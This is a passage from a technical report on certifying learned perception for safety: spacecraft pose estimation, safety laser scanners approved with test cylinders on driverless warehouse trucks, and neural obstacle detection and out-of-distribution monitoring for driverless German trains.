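Style augmentation made a modest difference in the laboratory and a very large one on the flight images. HRFormer-S and MobileViTv2-150 had almost equal scores in the laboratory, which gave no sign that their errors on the flight images would differ by a factor of 20.

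The flight sample is too small to be conclusive. Estimating the satellite's orientation exactly back to front in one image adds 7.2° to the average error over 25 images, so about five such mistakes could explain the whole difference. Park and D'Amico warn that the improvement from style augmentation has little statistical weight. Even if a network made no gross errors on the 25 images, the upper 95% confidence limit on its gross error rate would be 11%, and images from one mission share much of their lighting and background.

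Laboratory tests are a good way to reject a network, since one that fails under a lamp will probably also perform poorly in sunlight. Passing them is weaker evidence that a network will work in orbit, and a developer should test on several satellite models with different surface finishes before relying on the results.

### Mission acceptance and European guidance

The space agency or customer, rather than a safety regulator, decides during mission acceptance whether such a network is good enough for its spacecraft's mission. A wrong pose estimate can destroy two spacecraft and create debris, but on an uncrewed mission it does not endanger passengers.

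European missions commonly follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a collaboration between ESA, national agencies and industry associations. In a 2021 talk listed as *Handbook*, Brauer explained that the ECSS rules for software quality suited deterministic control programs but not systems that learn, so engineers could not verify machine learning for critical uses. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) responds to this gap with guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data, for training and testing models, and for running them inside a "safety cage". The handbook supports the standards with guidance, so a mission still has to set its own error limits. ESA has since run a project on verifying machine learning in space, with camera-based navigation as one of three test cases, as a step towards extending the handbook.

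A safety cage is generally conventional software that limits what a learned component can do. For pose estimation, it might reject an estimate that puts the target at an impossible distance. Church and Nikolian found that this check would catch only one flip in each set of laboratory images, because the other flips gave plausible distances. Filtering by the network's own confidence worked better. With one version of their network, discarding the 2% of images with the lowest confidence removed every flip. They worked out this threshold after seeing the results, so a mission would have to fix its threshold in advance and test it on new images.

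Software that tracks the target's motion can also correct isolated bad estimates. On a Stanford laboratory sequence that simulates holding position near the target, Hadfield and colleagues used such tracking to reduce the average rotation error from 7.2° to less than 1°. On a simulated approach, it fell from 2.4° to less than 1°. Both sequences used diffuse light. In direct sunlight, a glint or shadow may spoil many images in a row, so an acceptance test should include approaches under the sun lamp and measure how long the tracking stays accurate without a usable image.

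## Laser scanners approved with test pieces instead of object classes

Driverless industrial trucks move pallets, trolleys and parts around warehouses and factories, often among people on foot. To protect these people, the trucks usually have a safety laser scanner, a lidar that stops the truck when something enters a set area in front of it, called the protective field. The scanner detects obstacles without classifying them, so truck makers have long obtained approval without an object benchmark. The evidence for this class-free detection comes from tests with a few cylinders of known size and reflectance, whereas a camera system would need thousands of labelled images.

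The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61496-3 covers the scanner, and the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 3691-4 covers the truck.

### How the scanner measures distance

The scanner is a lidar that times the return of its infrared pulses. A pulse that comes back after 20 nanoseconds has travelled 6 m and struck something 3 m away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a flat plane, usually at about shin height. If a measured distance falls inside the protective field, the scanner switches off its outputs and the truck brakes. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) requires the outputs to switch off if the scanner loses power, so a cut cable also stops the truck.

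The method relies on diffuse reflection, the light that a rough surface scatters in all directions. According to *AOPDDR*, a glossary entry by the laser scanner maker SICK, even the very weak reflection from dark clothing is enough.

The beams also have to be close enough together. In one design that IEC describes, neighbouring beams are no farther apart than half the width of the smallest object to be detected, so that at least one complete beam hits it. For a leg-sized cylinder 70 mm wide at 5 m, the beams can be up to 35 mm, or 0.4°, apart. The standard covers scanners whose smallest detectable object is 30 to 200 mm wide, and a chain 10 mm thick is well below that range.

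### The test pieces

CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2008), the European version of an earlier edition, specifies three cylinders, each at least 0.3 m long and as wide as the smallest object the scanner must detect. The last column of the table converts their reflectance into how much light they send back towards the scanner, assuming the retroreflective material works as well in infrared as in visible light.

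| Test piece | Required reflectance | Light returned, compared with black |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.6–2.0%, nominally 1.8% | 1 |
| White | 80–90% | about 47 |
| Retroreflective | at least 330 candela per lux per square metre | about 58,000 |

The black cylinder tests whether the scanner can detect a faint echo. The retroreflective one, which sends light back to its source like the strips on a high-visibility vest, tests whether a very strong echo overloads the receiver and distorts the timing. CENELEC has since withdrawn this edition, but Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page for test targets, lists the same three values. The 2025 edition still bases its minimum reflectance on clothing.

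The black value comes from a German occupational safety institute's measurements of six black materials, including velvet, corduroy, shoe leather and a rubber boot. If these had been a random sample of clothing, and none had been darker than the test piece, up to 39% of clothing could still be darker at 95% confidence. Because the institute tested only black materials, the result is much stronger than that, but the argument still assumes that the institute found the darkest things people wear.

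CENELEC requires the scanner to detect the test pieces with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ throughout the protective field, which allows one miss in about 3.4 million. Establishing this by counting would take about 10 million trials without a miss, so engineers instead measure how much the distance readings scatter. If the errors are normally distributed, a reading is more than five standard deviations too long with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The scanner therefore also reacts to readings in a "tolerance zone" just beyond the field. With a standard deviation of 20 mm, random errors alone require a zone 100 mm deep.

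This probability applies to a scanner in working order, and separate rules cover faults. The 2008 edition requires the scanner to shut itself down within five seconds if a single fault weakens its detection. A scanner can detect such a fault by measuring a reference object inside its housing on every turn of the mirror. The 2025 edition also covers a type of device with less demanding requirements, which may take up to a minute, or until its next periodic test, to shut down.

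### From the scanner to the truck

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, defines a truck's path as the area swept by the truck, its load and any trailers. The truck needs a means of detecting people in that path. This can be a pressure-sensitive bumper or a contactless "virtual bumper", usually a laser scanner. For scanners, the standard refers to the 2018 edition of IEC 61496-3.

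The person-detection tests then check the complete truck. Testers usually represent a leg with an upright cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, and a person lying down with a cylinder 200 mm wide and 600 mm long on the floor. For truck tests, Acktar offers a slightly lighter black surface, with a reflectance of 2 to 6%. This would make sense, because these tests mainly check whether the scanner's position, its protective field and the brakes work together, and the scanner has already had to pass with the darker cylinder.

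The approval also depends on the building. In a white paper on the previous edition, the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the standard classifies zones by the clearance between truck and wall, the maximum speed and whether person detection is active. Person detection has to reach performance level d, which allows its safety function to fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. Depending on the zone, the operator may also have to add floor markings or extra warnings.

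The ISO standard excludes public roads, zones open to the general public, and hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates and freezers. It also assumes a level, smooth and prepared floor. An assessor can check most of these conditions by walking through the warehouse, but no one can tell from inspecting a building whether images taken there would resemble those in a benchmark.

### A worked protective field

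The field has to be at least as long as the distance the truck needs to stop:

L = v·t + v²/(2a) + allowances

Here v is the speed, t is the time from when the object enters the field until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. Suppose a loaded truck travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. The scanner takes 0.10 s to respond, the controls and brakes take another 0.25 s, and the truck then slows at 1 m/s². The allowances are 10% of the braking distance for worn brakes and 0.10 m for measurement error.

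| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Brake wear | Measurement error | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.53 m | 1.13 m | 0.11 m | 0.10 m | 1.86 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 1.05 m | 4.50 m | 0.45 m | 0.10 m | 6.10 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the length of the field. In a narrow aisle, a field that long would touch shelves at every bend, so trucks commonly switch between several fields according to speed and steering angle.

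The calculation can fail even if the scanner works perfectly. If an oily floor halves the deceleration, the slower truck in the table is still moving at about 1 m/s when it reaches an object detected at the edge of the field. No reflectance test would show this, so the assessor has to measure braking with the heaviest load on the worst floor along the route.

It also covers only people who stand or lie in the path. CENELEC requires the scanner to detect objects moving at up to 1.6 m/s, but the calculation makes no allowance for their movement. If someone walked towards the truck at 1.6 m/s without noticing it, the truck would still be travelling at about 1.2 m/s when they collided. The approval relies on people stopping or stepping aside, as most do.

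### What the cylinders assume

Three cylinders can represent a very large number of objects because, at a given distance, a lighter surface returns more light than a darker one and a wider object catches more beams than a narrower one. A scanner that detects the narrowest black cylinder at the far edge of the field should therefore also detect a wider grey one closer in. The retroreflective cylinder covers the opposite extreme of reflectivity. The same reasoning applies to unseen classes, so a scanner whose designers never thought of a belt loader will still trigger a stop for one if the belt loader scatters enough light and crosses the scanning plane.

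The first condition is based on clothing, so it is well founded only for detecting people. IEC acknowledges that a scanner may not detect objects darker than the clothing used to set the limit. It adds that protecting machinery or products can call for different requirements, because their materials differ from clothing. An operator worried about damage to an aircraft would need test pieces made of painted and polished aluminium.

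The second condition concerns shape. A person on foot nearly always has a leg in the scanning plane, but a tow bar lying on the ground may be below it, and the jet's tail at Felts Field would have been far above it. In a warehouse, the usual case is a forklift with raised forks. Suppose a parked forklift's forks are at waist height and stick out 1.15 m beyond its nearest part in the plane. The truck in the example would detect that part at 1.86 m and brake, but it would reach the fork tips after 0.71 m, still moving at about 1.4 m/s. A person carrying a long ladder presents the same problem.

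If a pallet overhangs the truck by 0.3 m on each side and the scanner's field is only as wide as the truck, a person beside the aisle can also be outside the field but in the way of the load. ISO's definition of the path includes the load for this reason, and the operator has to make sure that loads stay within the declared size.

Some assumptions about which objects occur remain. Draft requirements for industrial trucks that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment do not cover domestic animals because they "are not expected to be present in industrial environments". This assumption is reasonable for most factories but less obviously so for a barn or a warehouse with a guard dog.

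### Glass, mirrors and polished metal

A clean glass pane reflects about 8% of the light that strikes it head-on, more than four times as much as the black cylinder, but nearly all of this reflection is specular. IEC warns that a scanner may fail to detect a mirror-like object if it scatters a smaller share of the light than the black test piece does.

The warning includes no miss rate, but simple geometry shows how little of a clean pane a scanner can detect. If a scanner with a receiving window 50 mm wide faces an upright glass door, only beams almost exactly perpendicular to the glass return to the window, because the glass reflects the others off to the side. The returning beams hit a strip of glass 25 mm wide, whatever the distance. With beams 0.4° apart, one or two hit this strip from 2 m away, and from 5 m there may be none. If the door leans by just 1°, even the perpendicular beam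 returns about 70 mm above or below the scanner's centre at 2 m. The other beams pass through the glass and measure whatever is behind it.

Dust, scratches and fingerprints on a glass door scatter light, so the scanner may detect the door for weeks and then miss it after someone cleans it. A test on one day is therefore weak evidence that the scanner will keep detecting the door. The simplest remedy is a strip of matt tape across the glass at the height of the scanning plane.

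Mirrors and polished metal cause a related error. Suppose a polished steel cabinet stands 1.5 m ahead at an angle and deflects the beam to a wall 4 m from the cabinet. The scanner reports an object 5.5 m away in the direction of the cabinet, and the 1.86 m field appears clear. As long as the scanner matches each echo to the right pulse, a mirror can only make the measured path longer. A single mirror outside the field therefore can't create a false object inside it, but the scanner can miss a mirror that stands inside the field. False objects still matter for navigation, because the truck's map may show a nonexistent room behind the mirror.

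Retroreflectors cause the opposite problem by returning too much light. Some of it can spill into neighbouring measurements, so a reflective marker appears wider than it is, and a marker behind a person can disturb the distance reading at the person's edge. The standard's retroreflective cylinder covers the material of safety vests, but the prism reflectors that some sites install for navigation can be brighter. Another scanner of the same design can also cause false readings. IEC has tests for this and for light that reaches the scanner by more than one path.

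### Dust and fog

Dust on the scanner's window and dust in the air are different problems. For the window, CENELEC prescribes a test in which a foil imitates an even layer of dirt. In the air, fog or dust weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. The fraction that survives is

e^(−2αR)

where R is the distance and α the loss per metre. In fog so thick that people can see only 30 m, α is about 0.1 per metre. At 5 m, only 37% of the light survives, and black clothing that reflects 1.8% looks to the scanner like a surface that reflects less than 0.7%. A scanner that could barely detect it in clear air would then miss it.

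Fog and dust also scatter some light back to the scanner, which can look like a nearby object. Stopping for every cloud of steam is safe but makes a truck impractical, so manufacturers may filter out weak or brief echoes. Such a filter can also remove the echo from a dark trouser leg, so any test with the black cylinder has to run with the filter on.

### Safety-rated 3D cameras

A sensor that measures a volume instead of a plane removes the problem of raised forks, at least within its field of view. IEC (2018) added requirements and tests for such devices to the scanner standard, and the 2025 edition keeps them. These devices include time-of-flight cameras, which send out infrared light and measure a distance for every pixel, and laser scanners with two moving mirrors. Their test pieces have their own shapes, and the standard describes how to place the sensor so that it detects a hand, an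 arm or a whole body in time.

Approving a time-of-flight camera follows the same reasoning as approving a laser scanner. It has the same difficulties with glass and very dark surfaces, and its distance measurements can be wrong in a corner or beside a shiny wall because light bounces off several surfaces before it returns.

Stereo cameras work out distance by comparing two ordinary images, often without sending out light. The scanner standard excludes devices that depend on light from other sources, so stereo cameras have their own specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its 2022 version unchanged. Reflectance alone doesn't determine which objects are hardest for these cameras to detect. The software has to find the same detail in both images, which is difficult on a plain white wall however much light it reflects, so a test needs to vary patterns and contrast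 too.

### What is gained and lost by naming objects

A camera with a learned detector can give a truck information that no scanner provides. It can tell a person from a pallet, so the truck can slow down for the person at 10 m and pass the pallet at normal speed. It may recognise that someone is about to step out from between two shelves. It can also detect the forks above the scanning plane, if its training data included them.

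A neural network has no known worst-case test piece equivalent to the darkest cylinder for a laser scanner. A black jacket may be the hardest clothing to detect against a dark floor and a white one against a white wall, while a person crouching behind a box may be harder to detect than either. A reference object inside the housing can show that the camera still works, but not that the network would recognise the next person.

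IEC states that its scanner standard does not address the requirements for complex object classification. A learned person detector could meet the standard's rules for outputs, faults and response time, but this would not show that it recognises people. The 2025 edition refers to a separate series, IEC TS 62998, on safety-related sensors for protecting people, including a 2023 part on sensor technologies and algorithms. The edition matches that series' performance classes C and D to its own two types of device. A manufacturer still has to show which people, postures and surroundings the evidence covers. Even for devices within the scanner standard, the committee recommends independent expert review and considers a device unsuitable for safety uses if that review cannot establish a high level of confidence.

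The risk from a classification error depends on how the truck uses the classification. If recognising a person only makes the truck slow down earlier, while the scanner can still stop it, missing a person reduces comfort and perhaps the distance available for braking. If recognising a pallet lets the truck ignore an object in its protective field, a mistake can injure someone. Trucks need to ignore a load when they pick it up, because it has to enter the field. Engineers call this temporary suspension of a safety function "muting".

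The revision of ISO 3691-4 addresses this point. DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has an annex on muting with separate requirements for signals that locate the truck, detect an object and identify it. The draft also separates the person-detection tests for contact and non-contact devices and adds routine checks. Public comment on the international draft, DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), ended on 9 September 2026. Requiring the truck's position and the object's identity to agree would help, because a network that mistook a person kneeling in the middle of an aisle for a pallet could not then switch off the protection by itself.

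### Test pieces for learned systems

The test-piece method could extend to learned systems that output distance or occupied space, such as occupancy networks. Testers could place cylinders, foam forks and hanging beams in the field and check whether the system reports them in time. They would have to vary colour, pattern, lighting and background, and keep the test objects out of the training data, because a developer could otherwise train a network that detects every official cylinder but misses people.

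A cylinder cannot test a network that reports only people, because the network would be correct to ignore it. Dressed mannequins are the nearest substitute, but ten outfits, ten postures, ten backgrounds, ten kinds of lighting, five distances and five degrees of concealment make 250,000 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1% in each combination would take 300 trials without a miss per combination, or 75 million trials. If testers sample the combinations at random instead, 300 trials without a miss support that limit only for the average miss rate, and the network could still miss one posture every time.

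That average is also far worse than the scanner's one miss in 3.4 million. The comparison somewhat favors the scanner, because its figure applies only to objects like the test pieces and doesn't cover clean glass. Still, an assessor has a physical reason to trust the scanner to detect a person in ordinary clothes on a warehouse floor, and no comparable reason to trust the network.

For now, the more defensible design is one in which the scanner controls stopping and the learned detector only adds caution. The detector then needs no safety approval for stopping, and the operator can record what it misses in daily service by comparing its output with the scanner's. An airport can't use this design unchanged, because the IEC standard doesn't cover outdoor use. A baggage tractor with the same scanner would need further tests in rain, low sun and fog, on wet concrete, and with tow bars and polished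 fuselages as the test pieces.

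## Obstacle detection for driverless trains in Germany

A safety laser scanner can protect people in front of a warehouse truck because the truck stops within a few metres. A regional train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 480 m, far beyond the scanner's range. Developers of driverless trains therefore use cameras, long-range lidar and neural networks. The publicly funded German project safe.trAIn, whose partners included Siemens, worked out how to argue that such a system is safe on a regional train. The project ended in March 2025 (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025, *Safe.trAIn*). DIN's *safe train* explains that the partners developed the train as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The project therefore produced an example of a safety case, not an approved train.

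### Braking distance and an open list of hazards

Driverless metros have run since the 1970s. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, explain that most of them can operate on the assumption that the track is clear, because they have restricted access and platform doors. A regional line, by contrast, has level crossings, open platforms and unfenced track. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023), in *OSDaR23*, put the braking distances of rail vehicles at about five times those of road vehicles. A train also cannot steer around an obstacle, so it can only sound its horn and brake.

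Human drivers can also notice a person too late to stop. In measurements that Tagiew and colleagues collected, drivers typically noticed a person 240 m away by day and less than 60 m away at night. At 100 km/h, a train that starts braking 240 m from a person is still travelling at about 70 km/h when it reaches them.

The system also has to determine whether an object is in the train's path, since a person waiting on a platform is not an obstacle. At 480 m, an error of 0.2° in the estimated track direction shifts the predicted path by 1.7 m, enough to confuse the platform edge with the track. Most designs therefore include a separate track detector.

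No list of hazards can be complete. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) lists trees, rocks, cars, other trains, floods and landslides as heavy obstacles, but notes that the list is not exhaustive. Tagiew and colleagues mention reports of bicycles hanging from the overhead line. Trains rarely encounter such obstacles, so years of normal service mostly produce recordings of empty track.

### Rail datasets

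OSDaR23 was the first public rail dataset to combine several kinds of sensor with labels for many classes. It contains recordings from colour and infrared cameras, lidar and radar, made in Hamburg in September 2021. Its 1,534 labelled frames cover about two and a half minutes at the sensors' rate of ten frames per second.

| Dataset | Labelled material | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 multi-sensor frames | 20 classes, including people, animals and signals |
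| OSDaR26 | 15,646 multi-sensor frames | Similar labels, with rural scenes added |
| RAIL-BENCH, object detection | 2,500 images | Seven classes |
| DB InfraGO dataset | 88.2 minutes | Available on request |
| OSDaR-AR | 1,800 frames | Six kinds of virtual object |

The successors to OSDaR23 are much larger. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes 88 minutes of data from DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network. That is about 35 times as long as OSDaR23, but the nuScenes road benchmark has more than five hours.

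OSDaR23's class counts are more worrying than its total size. It has 73,421 labels for people, but only 14 for motorcycles and 79 for drag shoes, the metal wedges that hold wagons in place and can be left on a rail. Each label marks one object in one sensor at one moment, so a single motorcycle could account for all 14. Tagiew and colleagues say that a dataset must contain trees and rocks as potential obstacles, but neither has its own class in OSDaR23.

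RAIL-BENCH has an even shorter list of classes: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole, road vehicle, bicycle and person. It has no class for a cow or a fallen tree. But its test images come from different places than its training images, so its scores, unlike those from the Linz airport data, measure performance at unfamiliar locations.

*OSDaR-AR* (2026) addresses the missing obstacles by inserting a virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse and Indian elephant into three OSDaR23 sequences. The elephant is a sensible test of an unseen class, although a detector may react to traces of the computer graphics instead of the animal. The 1,800 frames also share only three backgrounds, so they amount to far fewer than 1,800 independent tests.

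### The top claim and the 1% target

European rules let a rail company justify a risk by following recognised codes of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the system with a similar one already in use. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) found no universal code for machine learning in safety-critical systems, and they consider driverless metros too different for a full comparison. The safe.trAIn project compared its system with a human driver, and its top claim is that the system is "overall as good as driver".

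Because obstacles are rare, the project set its target per encounter instead of per hour. The system may fail in at most 1% of the cases in which it has to detect something. Zeller treats this as the miss rate, measured over a set of scenarios with known answers. Showing that the system meets this limit at 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss, or about 470 with one miss.

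This number of staged tests is feasible, but the result depends on which scenarios the testers choose. If fallen trees make up 0.5% of the scenarios, a system that misses every one of them can still meet the target. Testing against a separate limit for each kind of obstacle would support a stronger claim, but it requires about 300 encounters with each kind.

The comparison with a driver is also uncertain. Thomas and Conrad cite research which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. A system with a 1% miss rate could therefore notice far more people than a driver does but prevent hardly any more collisions, unless it notices them sooner. The target needs to specify a detection distance as well as a miss rate. A German working group is preparing a specification of human driving performance, DIN SPEC 91516, that could provide a better reference.

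### The sub-claims and their evidence

Below the top claim, the safety case has five parts: suitable development processes, redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system gives its results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The project also listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, and the safety case must show that developers have dealt with each one.

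*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, in which engineers break each concern into goals, turn each goal into a yes-or-no requirement, and collect evidence that the system meets it. The paper works through three concerns for the track detector, which marks the image pixels that belong to the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports where the project stood on these and other concerns when it ended.

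| Concern | What the developers have to show | Proposed evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Labels are reliable, and the remaining errors do little harm | Checks by people; comparison of networks trained on correct and altered labels | Suitable methods exist |
| Lack of robustness | The score stays above a limit in every listed condition | Real images altered to imitate noise, poor light, dirt or bad weather | Suitable methods exist |
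| Synthetic data | Performance on synthetic images carries over to real ones | Comparison of scores and of activity inside the network | Not demonstrated |
| Corner cases | Performance is sufficient in rare and difficult situations | A way to find such cases, plus reliable out-of-distribution detection | Not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty | Developers have reduced it enough, and a monitor can track it | Uncertainty estimates and a runtime monitor | Not addressed |
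| Data drift | The system notices when conditions or its performance change | A runtime monitor | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |

For synthetic data, the first requirement is

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε

The score is the average overlap between the predicted and actual track. Schnitzer and colleagues add the comparison of internal activity because similar scores on one pair of datasets are not enough. They leave a team of experts to set ε and all the other limits, and warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence. No calculation links a given track score to the 1% target for the whole train. Zeller asks on one slide whether such metrics are really "evidence", and for what.

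The robustness evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. Developers have few real images taken in dense fog or through a dirty lens, so they alter clear images to simulate these conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to justify the claim that the altered images resemble real conditions. The project could not demonstrate such a resemblance for synthetic data, so its robustness tests also lack this justification.

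The redundant detectors could make up for some of this. Zeller's design combines a conventional lidar detector, a learned lidar detector, a learned camera detector and a map. The conventional detector could stop the train for an object outside the classes the learned detectors were trained on, as an occupancy network might. If two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of obstacles. But if fog blinds both in 2% of encounters, and each still misses 10% overall, both miss about 2.7%, well above the target.

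*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses slow freight trains with three independent detection modules and a voter. It concludes that high confidence is possible despite realistic neural network errors. An assessor would need test data from fog, darkness and low sun to decide whether the modules on a real train are independent enough for this result to apply.

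### How out-of-distribution scores work

Resolving several of the remaining concerns depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between scores computed by the perception network and scores computed by a separate model. A separate model takes extra computing time but is more independent of the network's errors.

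Confidence scores use the network's own output. The network gives each class k a raw value z_k, and a function called softmax converts these values into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A low highest class probability suggests that an object is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar object can also get a high probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw class values. Suppose a clearly visible person gets raw values of 8, 5 and 4 for three classes, and a shopping trolley that resembles none of the classes gets 1, −2 and −3. The highest probability is 94% in both cases. Comparing the highest raw values, 8 and 1, would distinguish the two objects.

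Distance scores compare an object's features, the list of numbers with which a network describes it, with those of familiar objects. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the object's feature list, μ is the average for a familiar class, and Σ describes how much the features usually vary. A deviation of 5 from the average gives a distance of 5 if the feature usually varies by 1, but only 0.5 if it usually varies by 10.

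PROWL, the monitor Zeller presents for safe.trAIn, stores typical features for each kind of object in the operational design domain and flags anything that matches none of them. In his examples, it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, which is a harmless cabinet beside the track. It can also flag a person in an unusual pose if the typical features are not visible. This is useful when the person is on the track, but the signal box would cause a false alarm every time a train passed unless the system also checked the box's position.

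Reconstruction scores come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The network is trained only on familiar images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests something new. However, a plain grey rock may be easy to rebuild even if the training images contained no rocks, while ordinary leaves are full of detail that the network reproduces badly. Hodge and colleagues note that these scores are less accurate near the boundary of the familiar data, and that combining them with a distance score helps.

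### Benchmarks and a theoretical limit

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used benchmark for unknown objects on roads. One of its measures is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unknown pixels. On its test with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, the softmax score wrongly flagged about 72%, a Mahalanobis score 87%, and a method that compares the image with a rebuilt version flagged 26%. By 2023, the best methods were below 5%, often helped by training images that contained other unfamiliar objects.

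Wrongly flagging even 5% of pixels is too much for a monitor that brakes a train, since it could mean false alarms in almost every image. Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects, so a method that finds every pixel of a cow but misses a small rock still finds nearly all the pixels that belong to unknown objects.

The railway benchmark RAIL-BENCH has five challenges, none of which tests how a system handles unknown objects. OSDaR-AR provides images suitable for such a test, but its six virtual objects in three places are too few to estimate how often a monitor would miss unfamiliar objects.

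Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no amount of familiar data is enough, in general, to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a method trained only on familiar data cannot come close to the best possible detector for every set of unfamiliar data that might later appear. Suppose a dark shape beside the track is sometimes a bush and sometimes a person crouching under a blanket, and the images are identical. The best decision depends on how often each occurs, and recordings of bushes don't contain that information.

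Detection can also be impossible to learn when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, if the unfamiliar inputs can be almost anything and the family of models is too limited. Fang, Li and colleagues found restricted settings in which it can be learned, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the family of models is rich enough. The theorem therefore does not make every monitor useless, but a developer has to state which unfamiliar objects a monitor should find and test it on those.

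### A day of missed and false alarms

Suppose a train runs for 16 hours a day and its monitor checks ten images per second, or 576,000 a day. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images, it flags 576 a day. Neighbouring images look alike, so suppose these come in runs of 20, with each run counting as one false alarm. The train then has about 29 false alarms a day, or one every 33 minutes.

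Suppose also that an obstacle of an unfamiliar kind appears in the train's path once every 100 days, and that the main detector misses 60% of these, the illustrative figure used earlier for unseen classes. Without a monitor, the train fails to detect 0.006 obstacles a day, or one every 167 days. The table shows three possible thresholds for the monitor.

| Threshold | Missed by the monitor | False alarms per image | False alarms per day | Obstacles missed by both per day |
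|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 288 | 0.00006, or one in 46 years |
| Middle | 5% | 0.1% | 29 | 0.0003, or one in 9 years |
| High | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.03, or one in 35 days | 0.0018, or one in 18 months |

At the middle threshold, the monitor raises about 3,000 false alarms for every real unfamiliar obstacle it flags. A remote operator who has to check them all will soon expect every alarm to be false. Emergency braking at every alarm would be worse, since it can injure standing passengers. Only the high threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms, and it still cuts undetected obstacles by 70%.

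The calculation assumes that the monitor misses the same share of objects whether or not the main detector finds them, but a small dark rock may be hard for both the monitor and the detector to see. An operator can accept more false alarms if an alarm only makes the train slow down until the next images are clear than if it triggers the emergency brake. Monitors of operating conditions in aircraft involve a similar trade-off.

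### What a monitor adds to the safety argument

Hodge and colleagues find uses for out-of-distribution detection throughout development. At the start, engineers should set a measurable target, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. During data collection, the detector's scores can reveal gaps in the training data, and before release they can be one of the criteria for accepting the software. In service, every alarm needs a planned response, such as switching to a safer mode or calling a person. If conditions have changed permanently, the developers have to update the model and the safety case.

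An alarm means that an input lies outside the evidence, not that it is dangerous. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe" and "familiar" as "safe". In their example, a robot trained only in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black ceiling, but its monitor may raise an alarm. The main detector can also miss a person on the track, who is a familiar input, without the monitor raising an alarm.

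The monitor therefore supports only the claim that the system will notice certain kinds of unfamiliar input at a stated rate. Even that claim needs separate tests. Hodge and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose, and that few studies report how long the calculation takes. At 100 km/h, a train travels 14 m during a half-second delay.

### Rail standards and approvals by late 2026

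The rail standard EN 50126 covers the development of safe railway systems and EN 50716 covers their software, but according to Zeller and Schnitzer, neither yet addresses how to develop and assure machine learning models. Annex C of EN 50716 describes the challenges of AI only in general terms. Thomas and Conrad write that the existing standards do not explain when AI is acceptable or how to certify it.

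The usual software checks also fit neural networks poorly. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and run tests until they have exercised all the code. But a network's behaviour comes mostly from its learned numbers, and a single random image can exercise nearly all of its code. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as "person on a straight track in fog", each with its own requirements and tests. This would make gaps in the tests easier to find, but it would not replace code coverage.

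safe.trAIn also contributed to new specifications. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, started DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 on operational design domains. Shared definitions would help an assessor compare safety cases, although they do not determine how many obstacles a train may miss.

A brief search found no approval of learned obstacle detection for driverless service on an open main line by late 2026, in Germany or elsewhere. The most advanced German project, AutomatedTrain, was presented in Berlin on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a Siemens train that drove itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. Braking at 0.8 m/s², a train can stop from that speed in about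 77 m, so the task is much easier than driving in regional service.

The project also tested obstacle detection on a Stuttgart commuter train in shadow mode, in which the system processes real scenes but does not control the train. Shadow mode works well for counting false alarms but less well for measuring misses, because the train rarely encounters an obstacle. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that driverless operation on open lines is technically feasible and describes the work as preparation for later approval.

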